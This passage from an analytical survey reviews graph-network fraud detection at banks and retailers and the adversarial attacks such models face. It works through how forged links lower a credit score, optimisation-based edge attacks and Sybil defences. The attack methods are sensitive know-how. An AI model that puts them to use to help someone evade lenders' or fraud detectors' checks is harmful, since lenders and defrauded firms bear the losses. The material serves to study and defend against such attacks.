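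Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100. They receive the highest-scoring cases, each with a short explanation written by a language model, and their decisions go back into the training data. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. By these figures, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, though the researchers put the gain beyond existing reviews at 60%. The new system differs from the old rules in almost every respect, so the comparison does not show how much the network columns contributed.

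In December 2024, India's central bank announced MuleHunter.ai, a model developed by its subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH, 2025). According to CDO Magazine, the tool analyses transaction patterns, draws on 19 patterns of fraud and started with a pilot at two public-sector banks. Moneycontrol later reported that five banks had adopted it. Angel One's *Banks Urged to Adopt MuleHunter AI for Curbing Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that a senior finance official urged the other banks to adopt it in May 2026.

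The public figures on MuleHunter's performance are hard to interpret. A central bank official said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy with the tool, according to Moneycontrol. But a model that flagged no accounts would be 97.4% accurate on the labelled accounts in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026), which come from the Innovation Hub's public data. The central bank governor said the tool detects 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to EaseMoney, but that figure also doesn't show how many alerts were wrong or how many mules the tool missed.

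Ahmad and Deodhar's own study is more informative, although it does not test MuleHunter. They used five years of Indian retail banking records, with 94,063 labelled accounts and about 238 million transactions. Their graph links accounts to their transactions and branches, and to each other through shared counterparties, addresses and postal codes. For each mule, the models were given only data recorded up to a day before the bank flagged the account, because records of a freeze or an investigation would reveal that it was a mule.

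The test set had 373 mules among 14,110 accounts. Three tree models had a PR-AUC between 0.721 and 0.733. A version of GraphSAGE reached 0.815, and RelGNN, a more complex graph network, reached 0.860. At cut-offs chosen beforehand, the GraphSAGE version caught 337 mules with 68 false alarms, while the best tree model caught 222 with 58 false alarms.

For a small team that can check only 100 accounts, however, XGBoost was at least as good. Of the 100 accounts it ranked highest, 99 were mules, compared with 92 and 96 for the two graph networks. The graph networks did better on longer lists. Their top 500 accounts contained about 340 mules, compared with about 281 for XGBoost, so a bank that could check 500 accounts would have found about 60 more mules with a graph network.

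The trees had no columns describing an account's neighbours, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the connection data and how much from using a graph network. The gap also depends on settings. When Ahmad and Deodhar's model sampled fewer neighbours beyond the first step, its PR-AUC was 0.746, barely above the trees' score. The cut-off date for honest accounts was always one day before the account's last transaction. A model might exploit that regularity, so the researchers recommend tying the date to something independent of the account's activity.

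### Promotion fraud at an online retailer

Meituan, a Chinese e-commerce company, loses money when organised groups exploit its discounts and sales bonuses. Some groups buy up subsidised milk and beer to resell, while local dealers recruit people to place small orders that earn the dealers cashback. Most participants are ordinary customers who also shop for themselves, so they are hard to spot from their own purchases. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph network that links two customers if they buy the same product on the same day and share something else, such as a location, a delivery contact, a store or a promotional link. Repeated matches strengthen the link between them.

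During one week in November 2024, Meituan ran the model alongside five other graph-based methods. On an average day it identified 37,517 fraudsters with a precision of 93%, and the company blocked 72,734 transactions and avoided losses of $27,945. GraphSAGE had the next-highest precision, at 46%. Precision was measured against Meituan's own rules for grading risky users, because there were too many people to check by hand. In an earlier offline test, staff checked a sample and found a precision of 91% and a recall of 70%.

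Over a year, the saving would come to about $10.2 million, which is surprisingly large because it roughly equals Meituan's estimate of its total annual loss from promotion abuse. The week may have been unusual, or the annual estimate may leave out losses that existing controls prevented.

The response to an alert depends on the risk grade. In one case the model found a group of 319 users, organised by three dealers, who had placed 2,565 orders. Meituan banned 162 of them for six months and 101 for one month, and warned the other 56. It also suspended the dealers' promotions and cashback for six months.

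The model's mistakes reflect its reliance on connections. In the ten largest groups that the researchers examined, the customers it wrongly flagged had bought from stores where fraud was happening, often the same popular products at the same time. Most were spared under Meituan's grading rules because they had bought little. The fraudsters that the model missed were mostly in groups of fewer than ten. Meituan's older XGBoost models, which use 239 columns of purchase statistics per user, could still catch these fraudsters, so the company benefits from running both.

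### Detectors for disguised fraudsters

A fraudster with many honest contacts can look honest after averaging. Several detectors try to prevent this by changing which neighbours count. CARE-GNN, from 2020, first makes a rough guess at each account's probability of fraud, $p$, from its current numbers. It then compares each pair of connected accounts:

$$S(v,u) = 1 - |p_v - p_u|$$

Suppose an account with a fraud score of 0.9 has four neighbours with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.45. If the model keeps only the half with scores closest to the account's, the mean rises to 0.75, and the honest contacts no longer make the account look honest. During training, the model adjusts the share of neighbours it keeps for each type of edge, and it gives more weight to the types where it keeps a larger share.

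This approach depends on the first guess. If a fraudster's own data look so normal that the guess is 0.1, CARE-GNN will keep the honest neighbours and discard the fraudulent ones.

PC-GNN, from 2021, also deals with the rarity of fraud. It picks fraud cases for training more often than their share of the data. It then drops neighbours that are too different according to a learned measure. During training, it also links known fraudsters to similar known fraudsters, which strengthens a signal that their real contacts would dilute.

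GAGA (2023) sorts neighbours into three groups instead of removing them: those labelled fraudulent, those labelled honest, and those without a label. The model averages each group separately, for each type of edge and each distance, then combines the averages using attention. A single fraudster among forty honest neighbours therefore gets a separate average, which the honest ones don't dilute. This helps little if nobody has investigated any of the neighbours, because they all fall into the unlabelled group.

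Fraudsters on the payment platform WeChat Pay seem to be especially well disguised. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Grad*, found a similarity of 83.2% between fraudsters and honest users there, compared with 41.8% in a public dataset of Amazon reviewers. Their detector adds artificial edges between accounts it classifies as similar, then passes messages along both these and the real edges. In an online test at WeChat Pay, it had a PR-AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.791 and 0.788 for the two graph models already in use. Blacklists and fixed rules block some users before the model runs. Experts check the accounts it rates as high-risk, and their findings are used to update both the model and the rules.

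The other results from WeChat Pay are less favourable to graph networks. On a set of 441,640 users, Grad scored 0.901 and a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores connections, scored 0.832. Only one other graph model beat the support vector machine, with 0.849. On a smaller set, the support vector machine again scored 0.832, while CARE-GNN scored 0.699. Yang and colleagues did not test tree models.

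### Graph networks against trees with neighbour statistics

A tree model can use connections if someone adds them to its table. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *GADBench*, did this with a fixed rule that needs no training. For each account $v$ they averaged the neighbours' data, repeated this to reach accounts further away, and gave the trees all the results together:

$$\text{score}(v) = \text{Trees}\left(\left[h_v^{(0)},\, h_v^{(1)},\, \dots,\, h_v^{(L)}\right]\right)$$

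Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the account's own row, $h_v^{(1)}$ is the average over its neighbours, and so on up to $L$ steps. With 20 original columns and two steps, the trees use 60 columns as input. On most datasets, more than two steps brought no significant gain.

The benchmark compares 29 models on ten datasets of real anomalies, including fraudulent users, fake reviews and overdue loans. The table gives PR-AUC after tuning. The average leaves out the largest dataset, on which some models could not finish training within a day.

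| Dataset | Boosted trees, own data only | Boosted trees with neighbour averages | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine datasets | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.496 |
| T-Finance, payments | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.894 |
| Elliptic, Bitcoin payments | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.620 |
| DGraph-Fin, overdue loans | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

Using connections improved the tree models on all three financial datasets, but on average even tree models without them beat the best graph network. Tang and colleagues say the likely reason is that fraud cases form many small clusters scattered among honest ones. Tree models can draw a separate boundary around each cluster, while graph networks tend to draw smoother boundaries. Graph networks did relatively well where the data came from text.

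Detectors designed to find disguised fraudsters had mixed results. With only 100 labelled examples from the review site Yelp, CARE-GNN scored 0.687 and the trees with neighbour averages scored 0.248. With 70% of the data used for training, the trees scored 0.870 and CARE-GNN 0.811. On the Amazon reviewers, the trees scored higher with both amounts of training data, and with 100 labels they scored 0.844 to CARE-GNN's 0.590. PC-GNN averaged 0.467 over the nine datasets, lower than trees that ignored connections. The benchmark doesn't include GAGA.

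Graph networks can fall further behind trees in the inductive setting that banks need, where the test cases are withheld from the graph during training. On the Bitcoin data, trees with neighbour averages scored 0.896 and the best graph network tested scored 0.866 when the graph included the test cases. When Tang and colleagues withheld them, the trees fell to 0.762 and the best graph network to 0.254. On the loan data, however, a graph network was slightly ahead in the inductive setting.

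A more recent test on the Bitcoin data had a similar result. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.821, higher than any of the graph networks. The paper recommends that firms try trees first and use a graph network only if it performs better on new data. However, nearly half of the dataset's 165 columns summarise neighbouring transactions, so the forest also used information about connections.

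*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) also argues for simple models with well-designed graph columns, and adds that most graph networks still do not scale to practical use. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that has generated and selected graph columns in production for over two years and processes millions of accounts a day. It reports a tenfold improvement over baseline methods in uncovering hidden fraud groups.

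The recent results in favour of graph networks contradict this less than they seem to. In the Indian mule study, the trees had no neighbour averages. The IBM payment data are synthetic, and the trees tested on them had statistics on each account's own payments but nothing about how money moved further along. A fairer test would give the trees in both studies columns for the neighbours, and perhaps for cycles and scatter-gather patterns. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for using connections is stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of model.

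### Labels, synthetic data and selective publication

Fraud detectors learn from fraud someone has already found. *DELATOR* (2022), a study at the Brazilian bank Inter, labeled clients as suspicious if the bank's staff had reported them to the authorities. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the staff's suspicions. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that it also learns to treat an undetected ring of money mules as normal, and that no test on the same labels can reveal the mistake. Feedback from analysts doesn't fully solve this, because analysts at banks like OCBC mostly investigate accounts the model has already flagged.

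The labels can also favour one type of model. Some of Meituan's labels came from its existing XGBoost models, so a graph network that disagreed with them would look wrong even when it was right. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this by having staff check a sample of newly flagged users. Many were real fraudsters, and extrapolating from the sample gives about 21,000 in the full dataset.

Synthetic data have complete labels, so Hertha could measure how many illicit accounts its models missed. But the data's designers choose the shapes that criminal payments form, and a detector may do well because it looks for those same shapes. Hertha withheld three kinds of scheme from training to reduce this problem, although the same designers had created those too. Real launderers may also change their behaviour once a detector starts to catch them.

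Selective publication is as much a concern here as in credit scoring. OCBC's staff wrote the study of its mule detector, and employees of WeChat Pay and Meituan helped write the studies of their companies' systems. Zhang and colleagues at OCBC observe that published work rarely reports how systems perform in production. Firms also have a good reason to withhold details, since describing which connections raise suspicion would help fraudsters avoid them.

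## Theory of how far a forged connection can move a score

In the first section, a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 rejected the shopkeeper because her own risk of 0.8 and her neighbours' 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.8. Suppose she now adds links to three customers whose risk is 0.1. Her shop is exactly as risky as before, but her score becomes

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{6} = 0.45$$

and she gets the loan. With only two new links she would have scored 0.52.

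### How many links an applicant needs

The same calculation works for any applicant. Let $n$ be the number of values the lender averages, including the applicant's own, and $S$ their sum. Let $\tau$ be the cut-off and $a$ the risk of each new contact. After $k$ new links the average is $(S + ka)/(n + k)$, and the applicant passes once this falls below $\tau$. If $a$ is below $\tau$, rearranging gives

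$$k > \frac{S - \tau n}{\tau - a}$$

For the shopkeeper this is (2.4 − 1.5)/0.4 = 2.25, so she needs three links. An applicant with the same mean of 0.8 over 30 values needs more than (24 − 15)/0.4 = 22.5, so 23. In both cases the number of new links must exceed 75% of the number of existing values. Averaging is therefore easiest to manipulate for people with few connections. Many of them are probably the applicants with thin records whom lenders hope to judge better with a graph.

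The number of links the shopkeeper would need depends on the contacts' own risk. With contacts at 0.4, the shopkeeper would need ten links, and with contacts at 0.5 or above, no number would be enough.

Under sum aggregation, the three links raise her total from 2.4 to 2.7, which counts against her if a higher total means higher risk. But this effect depends on how the model represents risk. If the model subtracts 0.5 from every value before summing, each safe contact contributes −0.4, and the three links lower her total from 0.9 to −0.3. The shifted total is negative exactly when the mean is below the cut-off, which first happens at the third link. A model can learn such a shift during training, so choosing sum aggregation does not protect against forged links.

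The same principle holds with attention, but the number of links needed changes. In the first section's example, the model gave raw coefficients of 2 to the shopkeeper's own data, 1 to the neighbour at 0.7 and 0 to the neighbour at 0.9. She needs eight new contacts if the model gives each a raw coefficient of 0, but only two if it gives each a 2. In the Sberbank team's model, her payments would also influence these coefficients.

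In a second round of message passing, the contacts' other connections also affect her score. If the three contacts are new accounts that deal only with her, her risk raises each of them to 0.45 in the first round. If her old neighbours also deal only with her, the second round leaves her at 0.57, and the lender rejects her again. She would need eight such accounts to be approved. But if each contact also deals with nine other people at 0.1, her link raises that contact only to 0.16, and she ends at 0.42. A deeper model offers some protection against new accounts with no other connections, but much less against links to established good customers.

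### The attack as an optimisation problem

A real model has several layers of learned weights, so an attacker can't solve for $k$ by hand. Researchers state the attack as a search instead. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write it in essence as

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,:\;\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \,\le\, \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X)\right)$$

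As in the training formula, $A$ holds the connections and $X$ the nodes' own data, while $\tilde{A}$ is the altered version of $A$. The term $\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0$ counts the changed entries, $\Delta$ is the budget, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error. This is an evasion attack, so the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. A poisoning attacker must also anticipate the weights the model will learn from the altered graph.

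The shopkeeper is calculating the smallest budget that works. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes this problem from the one most existing attacks address, which is to find the most damaging edges within a budget fixed in advance. The minimum is often more useful to a lender, who can compare it with what a link costs.

The search is hard because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. An attacker could join or separate any of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs among $N$ accounts, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 accounts and about 500 billion for a million. With 1,000 accounts, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose three pairs to change. An applicant who can only add links of her own has far fewer options. The shopkeeper, for example, has 997 candidates among 1,000 accounts and about 165 million ways to choose three.

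With simple averaging, a forger doesn't need to search, because the best contacts are the ones with the lowest risk. With several layers, the value of one edge depends on which others exist, so ranking edges one at a time can miss the best combination. Geisler and colleagues note that the general problem is often NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

#### From yes-or-no edges to fractions

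Gradient methods need inputs that can change by small amounts, but an edge either exists or doesn't. The usual solution is to pretend that edges can exist in part. Give each possible link $j$ a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and let $x_j$ be that contact's risk. The shopkeeper's score is then

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{2.4 + \sum_j s_j x_j}{3 + \sum_j s_j}$$

When all the strengths are zero, the slope for contact $j$ is $(x_j - 0.8)/3$. This is −0.23 for a contact at 0.1 and −0.07 for one at 0.6, so the slopes rank every candidate without trying any of them. The slopes only approximate the effect of adding a whole edge. The first link to a contact at 0.1 lowers her score by 0.175, not 0.23, because the slope flattens as the link's strength increases.

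Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into a full attack in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. They adjust the strengths by projected gradient descent, which Papalamprou and Terzis used on borrowers' data. After each step, they bring the strengths back within the budget by subtracting the same amount from all of them, then raising any negative values to 0 and lowering any values above 1 to 1. If the budget is 2 and three strengths have reached 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, subtracting 0.15 leaves 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Finally, the attacker treats the strengths as probabilities, draws many sets of whole edges and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget. In the example, the first edge appears in every draw and the third in about a quarter of them.

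An earlier method, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), uses the slopes directly, without the fractions. It computes a slope for every pair of nodes, connected or not, then adds or deletes the edges with the steepest slopes. For attackers who can see only the model's decisions, the paper describes a program trained by trial and error. The program chooses one end of an edge, then the other, so with 1,000 nodes it compares about 2,000 options per edge instead of a million.

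Memory is the other obstacle. According to Geisler and colleagues, an attack that stores a number for every pair of nodes needs about 20 GB on a graph of only 19,717 nodes. Their method works on a random block of possible edges, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random candidates, so its memory use depends on the size of the block. They ran attacks on single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes, which is about the number of clients in the Sberbank team's transfer graph. The size of a bank's graph therefore doesn't by itself rule out such a search.

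An attacker who wants to cause as many wrong decisions as possible must also choose which measure of error to maximise. Suppose a borrower who will default already scores 0.3, so the lender wrongly accepts him. Lowering his score to 0.1 raises the cross-entropy loss by 1.10 but doesn't change the decision. Lowering another future defaulter's score from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.20 but reverses the decision. Geisler and colleagues found that attacks that maximise average cross-entropy waste much of their budget on borrowers who are already misclassified, and they propose measures that concentrate on accounts near the cut-off. Studies that use cross-entropy may therefore understate how vulnerable a model is.

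All these gradient methods assume a white-box attacker, and Geisler and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the graph and the labels. These assumptions are realistic for a lender testing its own model, but not for most applicants. The methods also usually let the attacker join any two accounts and delete old edges, whereas an applicant can't erase last year's payments from a bank's records or make two strangers trade with each other. However, the shopkeeper didn't need gradients, because she only had to guess that links to good payers help.

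### When a changed score is correct

A model can be right to lower a score after new connections appear. If the shopkeeper starts selling to three sound firms, her income depends less on any one customer, and she may be less likely to default. Dai, Li and colleagues therefore count a change as an attack only if the true answer stays the same. When nobody knows the true answer, they fall back on limiting the number of changes and how far apart the newly connected nodes may be.

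*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a few changes to a graph can change the correct answer. It compares the model under test with a reference classifier that stands in for the truth, starting from cases where the two agree. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer but not the reference's. If only the reference's answer changes, the model is over-robust, meaning that it ignores evidence it should have used.

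They tested this on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Nodes had about four connections on average, mostly to their own class. Because they designed the process that generated the graphs, they could calculate the most likely class of any node exactly. They then linked each test node to members of the other class. The table shows how often this changed the node's most likely class, depending on how informative the node's own data were.

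| Best accuracy, own data only | Best accuracy with connections | Class changes after 1 link | After 2 links | After 3 links | After 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |
| 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 47.0% |
| 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

In the first row, a model that kept the same answer after three new links would be wrong almost half the time. In the last row, three new links should almost never change the answer. To judge a model, a lender therefore has to compare how much its scores move with how much they should move. The right amount of movement depends on how good the lender's other data are.

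Some of the robustness that researchers measure is over-robustness, meaning that a model keeps its prediction even after an attack has changed the most likely class. For a common type of graph network, where the nodes' own data gave 59% accuracy, Gosch and colleagues attribute 30.3% of the measured robustness to over-robustness under a weak attack and 11.4% under a stronger one. They also prove that, for a newly added node, the best possible classifier has both optimal accuracy and optimal robustness as they define it.

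But that proof is less reassuring for lenders than it seems, because the reference classifier treats every edge as if the ordinary process had produced it. If someone forges three links, the classifier updates its answer as though they were real. In these graphs, a node's data and edges determine its most likely class, but whether a borrower repays is a separate fact that does not change when she pays three strangers to appear in her records. The theory therefore fits real trade with sound partners better than it fits forged connections. To tell the two apart, a lender needs information about why a link exists, such as whether goods were delivered or money was returned the next day, which a record of who is connected to whom does not contain.

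### When borrowers choose their ties with the score in mind

The analysis so far assumes that only one applicant tries to influence her score. If lenders openly used connections, many people would have a reason to choose friends and partners with their scores in mind, which could change what a connection indicates about anyone's credit. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models this case, in which the ties are real but people form them partly to improve their scores.

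Each person $i$ has a true creditworthiness $x_i$, where higher is better, unlike the risk scores above. People meet at random and see each other's type. Each pair has a random level of mutual liking, and both sides must agree to a friendship. The chance that two people who meet become friends is

$$e^{-\phi\,(x_i - x_j)^2 / 2}$$

When nobody cares about scores, $\phi = 1$. Even then, similar people become friends more often, so the model assumes homophily from the start. A larger $\phi$ means people are more selective.

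The lender sees only a noisy signal $y_i$ of each person's type, with precision $c$ (one divided by the variance of the noise). If $\phi = 1$ and person $i$ has $n_i$ friends, the lender's best estimate and its precision are

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{\rho_i}\left[c\,y_i + \frac{c}{c+1}\sum_{j} y_j\right], \qquad \rho_i = c + \frac{c}{c+1}\,n_i$$

where the sum runs over the friends. Each friend's signal has $1/(c+1)$ times the weight of the person's own. With $c = 1$ it counts half as much, and with $c = 9$ only a tenth as much, so a lender with good records on the applicant is harder to sway through her contacts. Distance weakens the effect further. In a chain of four people with $c = 1$, the person at one end gets a weight of 0.62 on her own signal, 0.24 on her friend's, and 0.10 and 0.05 on the two beyond.

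Wei and colleagues then let people care about the estimate $\mu_i$ as well as about friendship, and use a weight, here called $\lambda$, for how much they care. A friend with a low type now costs something, so people become more selective. Since both sides must agree, the person with the higher type decides. Let $N$ be the average number of friends when nobody cares about scores. If $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $N$, at least one equilibrium exists in which everyone is equally selective and nobody gains by deviating. The selectivity in any such equilibrium, $\phi^*$, satisfies

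$$1 < \phi^* < \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{N}\right)^{-2}$$

The average number of friends falls to $N/\sqrt{\phi^*}$. With $N = 20$ and $\lambda = 5$, selectivity stays below 1.78 and people keep more than 15 friends on average.

This has two opposite effects on the lender. There are fewer friends to learn from, but each is more like the applicant and so tells the lender more. Combining the results of Wei and colleagues, the average precision of the score is

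$$c + \frac{cN\sqrt{\phi}}{c + \phi}$$

and comparing this with its value at $\phi = 1$ shows that scores become more accurate exactly when $c > \sqrt{\phi^*}$. Wei and colleagues state the result without $\phi^*$. Accuracy rises if $c$ is at least $N/(N - \lambda)$ and falls if $c$ is 1 or less.

If $N = 20$ again and selectivity settles at 1.5, precision rises from 15.3 to 16.0 when $c = 2$ but falls from 7.2 to 6.6 when $c = 0.5$. A lender with poor signals needs many of them to average out the noise, and selective friendship reduces their number. Strategic behaviour therefore does most harm where lenders know little about individuals, which is where they have the strongest reason to use connections. It also does more harm when people care a lot about their scores, because a higher $\lambda$ allows greater selectivity.

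A second version has only two types of people, good and bad risks. When both want credit, bad risks start to reject one another too, although less often than good risks reject them, so people with poor credit can become isolated even from each other. Having many friends then becomes a favourable sign in itself, and if bad risks are selective enough, even a friend with a poor signal can raise a borrower's score. In another extension, people can work to become better risks, and connections can increase their incentive to do so. The lender's use of connections then changes real risk as well as scores.

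The model leaves out forged connections. Its results depend on mutual consent, and Wei and colleagues note that if anyone could link to anyone, a connection to a creditworthy person would be weak evidence of creditworthiness. Payments come closer to that case than friendships do. Wei and colleagues also don't model the trading of friendships, but they say such a market would require that the lender can't tell bought ties from real ones, that the seller earns enough to outweigh the harm to her own score, and that trading is rare enough for the data to remain useful to the lender.

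The averaging example suggests that the second condition is easy to meet. When the contact with nine other good customers linked to the shopkeeper, her risk rose only from 0.10 to 0.16, still far below the cut-off. A well-connected good payer could sell several such links before her own loan was at risk. The third condition is then the most likely to fail, because sellers have little reason to stop.

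### Limits on fake accounts

A borrower who can't persuade or pay real customers to connect with her could create fake ones. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many fake identities. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) proposes a defence for systems, such as file-sharing networks, that have no central authority to check who is real. Fake accounts can link to one another without limit, but each link to an honest user, called an attack edge, requires that user's trust. If trust is hard to gain, the fake accounts may form a large region that only a few attack edges connect to the rest of the graph.

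SybilGuard limits how many fake accounts can get in through each attack edge, a connection between a fake account and an honest one. Each account sends out a route through the graph, and an honest user accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross. Every node pairs its incoming edges with its outgoing edges in a fixed way, so two routes that enter a node by the same edge also leave by the same edge and stay together. All routes that leave the fake region through the same attack edge therefore merge. The nodes along the merged route register only a limited number of accounts, so the remaining fakes cannot show a valid crossing.

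Yu, Gibbons and colleagues prove in *SybilLimit* that their successor to SybilGuard limits accepted fakes to on the order of $\log n$ per attack edge in a network of $n$ honest users, compared with $\sqrt{n}\,\log n$ for SybilGuard. In a test with a million simulated honest users, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge and SybilGuard about 2,000. For accepted fakes to outnumber honest users, an attacker would need about 100,000 attack edges against SybilLimit but only 500 against SybilGuard. Neither bound depends on how many fakes the attacker creates.

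Both protocols need honest users' routes to stay mostly among honest users. If there are $g$ attack edges, a random walk of $l$ steps from a random honest user crosses into the fake region with probability at most

$$\frac{g\,l}{n}$$

With a million users and ten steps, the bound is below 1% for 1,000 attack edges. For 100,000 it reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The graph must also be fast-mixing, meaning that a short random walk ends up almost anywhere among the honest users.

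#### Whether links to honest users are scarce

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) contradicts the assumption that fake accounts mostly link to each other. Of the more than 660,000 fakes it examined on Renren, then China's largest social network, over 70% had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per fake. Most links between fakes seem to have been accidental, because the attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend and some of those were fakes.

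In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, real users accepted on average 26% of requests from the fake accounts and 79% of requests from the genuine ones. But sending a request takes almost no effort, and at a 26% acceptance rate, someone who needs three links has to send about twelve requests.

*The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, reports similar results from an experiment that ran automated fake accounts on Facebook for about eight weeks. Strangers accepted about 19% of the first requests, according to The Register (2011). The programs then approached friends of the people who had accepted, and 2,079 of 3,517 (59%) accepted. One accepted link made the next easier to get, which is the opposite of what the defence requires.

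In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on a Facebook graph, giving each fake account many links to honest users and none to other fakes. They then ranked the accounts by trustworthiness using five defences. SybilLimit had a ROC-AUC of 0.45, SybilGuard 0.44, and the other three between 0.34 and 0.49, where chance is 0.5. The defences did no better than chance because the fakes did not form a separate region of the graph.

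The assumption does hold in some places. On the Spanish network Tuenti, a related method found large clusters of fakes with few links to real users, although Alvisi and colleagues note that the operators did not disclose how many fakes remained outside these clusters. Simple checks can also push attackers towards that pattern. Suppose a network flags accounts whose requests are accepted less than half the time, and honest users accept 10% of requests from fakes. A fake that sends 100 requests to honest users gains 10 links and must add at least 80 friendships with other fakes to avoid the flag. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, it gains 26 links and needs only 48 fake friendships, so the check becomes much weaker as people become less careful about whom they accept.

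These schemes can also mistake honest people for fakes. *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Gummadi and Mislove, 2010) compared several of them, and Alvisi and colleagues concluded from this comparison that they all in effect look for tightly connected communities. A village whose traders deal mainly with one another can therefore look like a cluster of fakes. SybilLimit also works best after removing everyone with fewer than five links, which removed more than 85% of the nodes in a graph of Wikipedia editors. A lender that did this would exclude many of the people it hoped to reach.

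Yu and colleagues point out that a trusted authority can stop Sybil attacks by checking identities or charging for accounts. Banks do check identities, so creating an account is harder at a bank than on a social network, but creating an edge may be easier, since a transfer of one cent needs no acceptance. SybilGuard and SybilLimit bound the number of fake accounts that get in per link, which is a different problem from the lender's. The shopkeeper is a real customer who needs three links to other real customers, and neither method would stop her.

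## Attack experiments on payment, insurance and interbank graphs

Researchers have warned about borrowers like the shopkeeper since at least 2018. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai and colleagues observed that a credit model may learn to rate anyone with many high-credit connections as trustworthy. A criminal could easily exploit this, they wrote, by connecting with people on Facebook or LinkedIn. Four of the seven researchers worked at Ant, the company behind the supply-chain data described earlier. The team didn't test a credit model. In their one experiment on financial data, they attacked a model that looks for abnormal transactions.

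### One deleted edge among online payments

The graph in that experiment covered one day of transactions on an e-commerce platform, with about 2.4 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million edges. The model was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and widely used GNN that takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours. In each case, the attacker could make only one change, deleting an edge within two steps.

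On 812 test cases, the model's accuracy before the attack was 88.67%. Deleting a random edge lowered it to 87.44%. The trial-and-error program described in the previous section, which sees only the model's decisions, lowered it to 85.43%, or about 26 more mistakes. An exhaustive search of all permitted deletions lowered it to 85.22%, so the program did nearly as much damage as a single deletion could do. The white-box method, which uses slopes, was slightly less effective, lowering accuracy to 86.33%, probably because slopes are only approximate.

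Dai and colleagues then ran the trained program on 800 other cases without letting it query the model about them. Accuracy fell from 91.88% to 89.10%, while an exhaustive search lowered it to 88.88%. An attacker must therefore be able to learn the model's weak spots on one set of accounts and exploit them on another. Attacking without queries could help a real attacker, because repeated queries to a payment company's model would probably attract attention. The researchers also tried a defence that needs little extra computation, deleting random edges during training, but it raised accuracy under the program's attack only from 85.43% to 85.80%.

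The effect was small partly because the attack deleted only one edge. Dai and colleagues say two changes would reduce accuracy to 60% or lower, but they don't say which of their four graphs this refers to. They deleted only one edge because most nodes have few, so removing two might change the correct answer.

Deleting an edge is also nearly the opposite of what a dishonest borrower would do, although a fraudster can sometimes avoid creating one, for instance by using a different card. Attackers who can do both tend to add edges. When Jin and colleagues let an attack add or delete edges in a citation network, with total changes limited to 5% of its 5,069 edges, it added 226 and deleted 27. The e-commerce test therefore probably left out the more damaging kind of change.

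### How later papers repeated the credit example

In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) repeated the warning about credit scores without the missing experiment. They wrote that GCNs are often used to evaluate people's credit, which lets criminals raise their scores by connecting to high-credit users. Of the three works they cite for this, one is the paper by Dai and colleagues, and the other two date from 2001 and 2015, before the GCN existed. The original warning described a possible attack, but they presented credit scoring with GCNs as common practice, with little evidence that lenders used such models.

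Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on four citation networks and a graph of Reddit posts. The attacker added fake papers to a citation network to make a GCN assign a real paper to the wrong subject. With ten fake papers and 20 new edges per target, the strongest attack in one comparison cut accuracy on 50 chosen papers from 92.8% to 18.8%.

The fall is large, but papers in this network have only about four connections each, so ten new neighbours easily outnumber the real ones. The Sberbank team's transfer graph has about 200 connections per client. Under simple averaging, the number of forged links an applicant needs grows in proportion to the number of existing ones, so a bank can learn little about its typical client from this result. The result may be more relevant to applicants with very few connections.

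The example changed again in the survey by Jin and colleagues, where the fraudsters aim to evade fraud detection rather than get a better credit score. The survey's experiments didn't test either version, since they used two citation networks and a network of political blogs.

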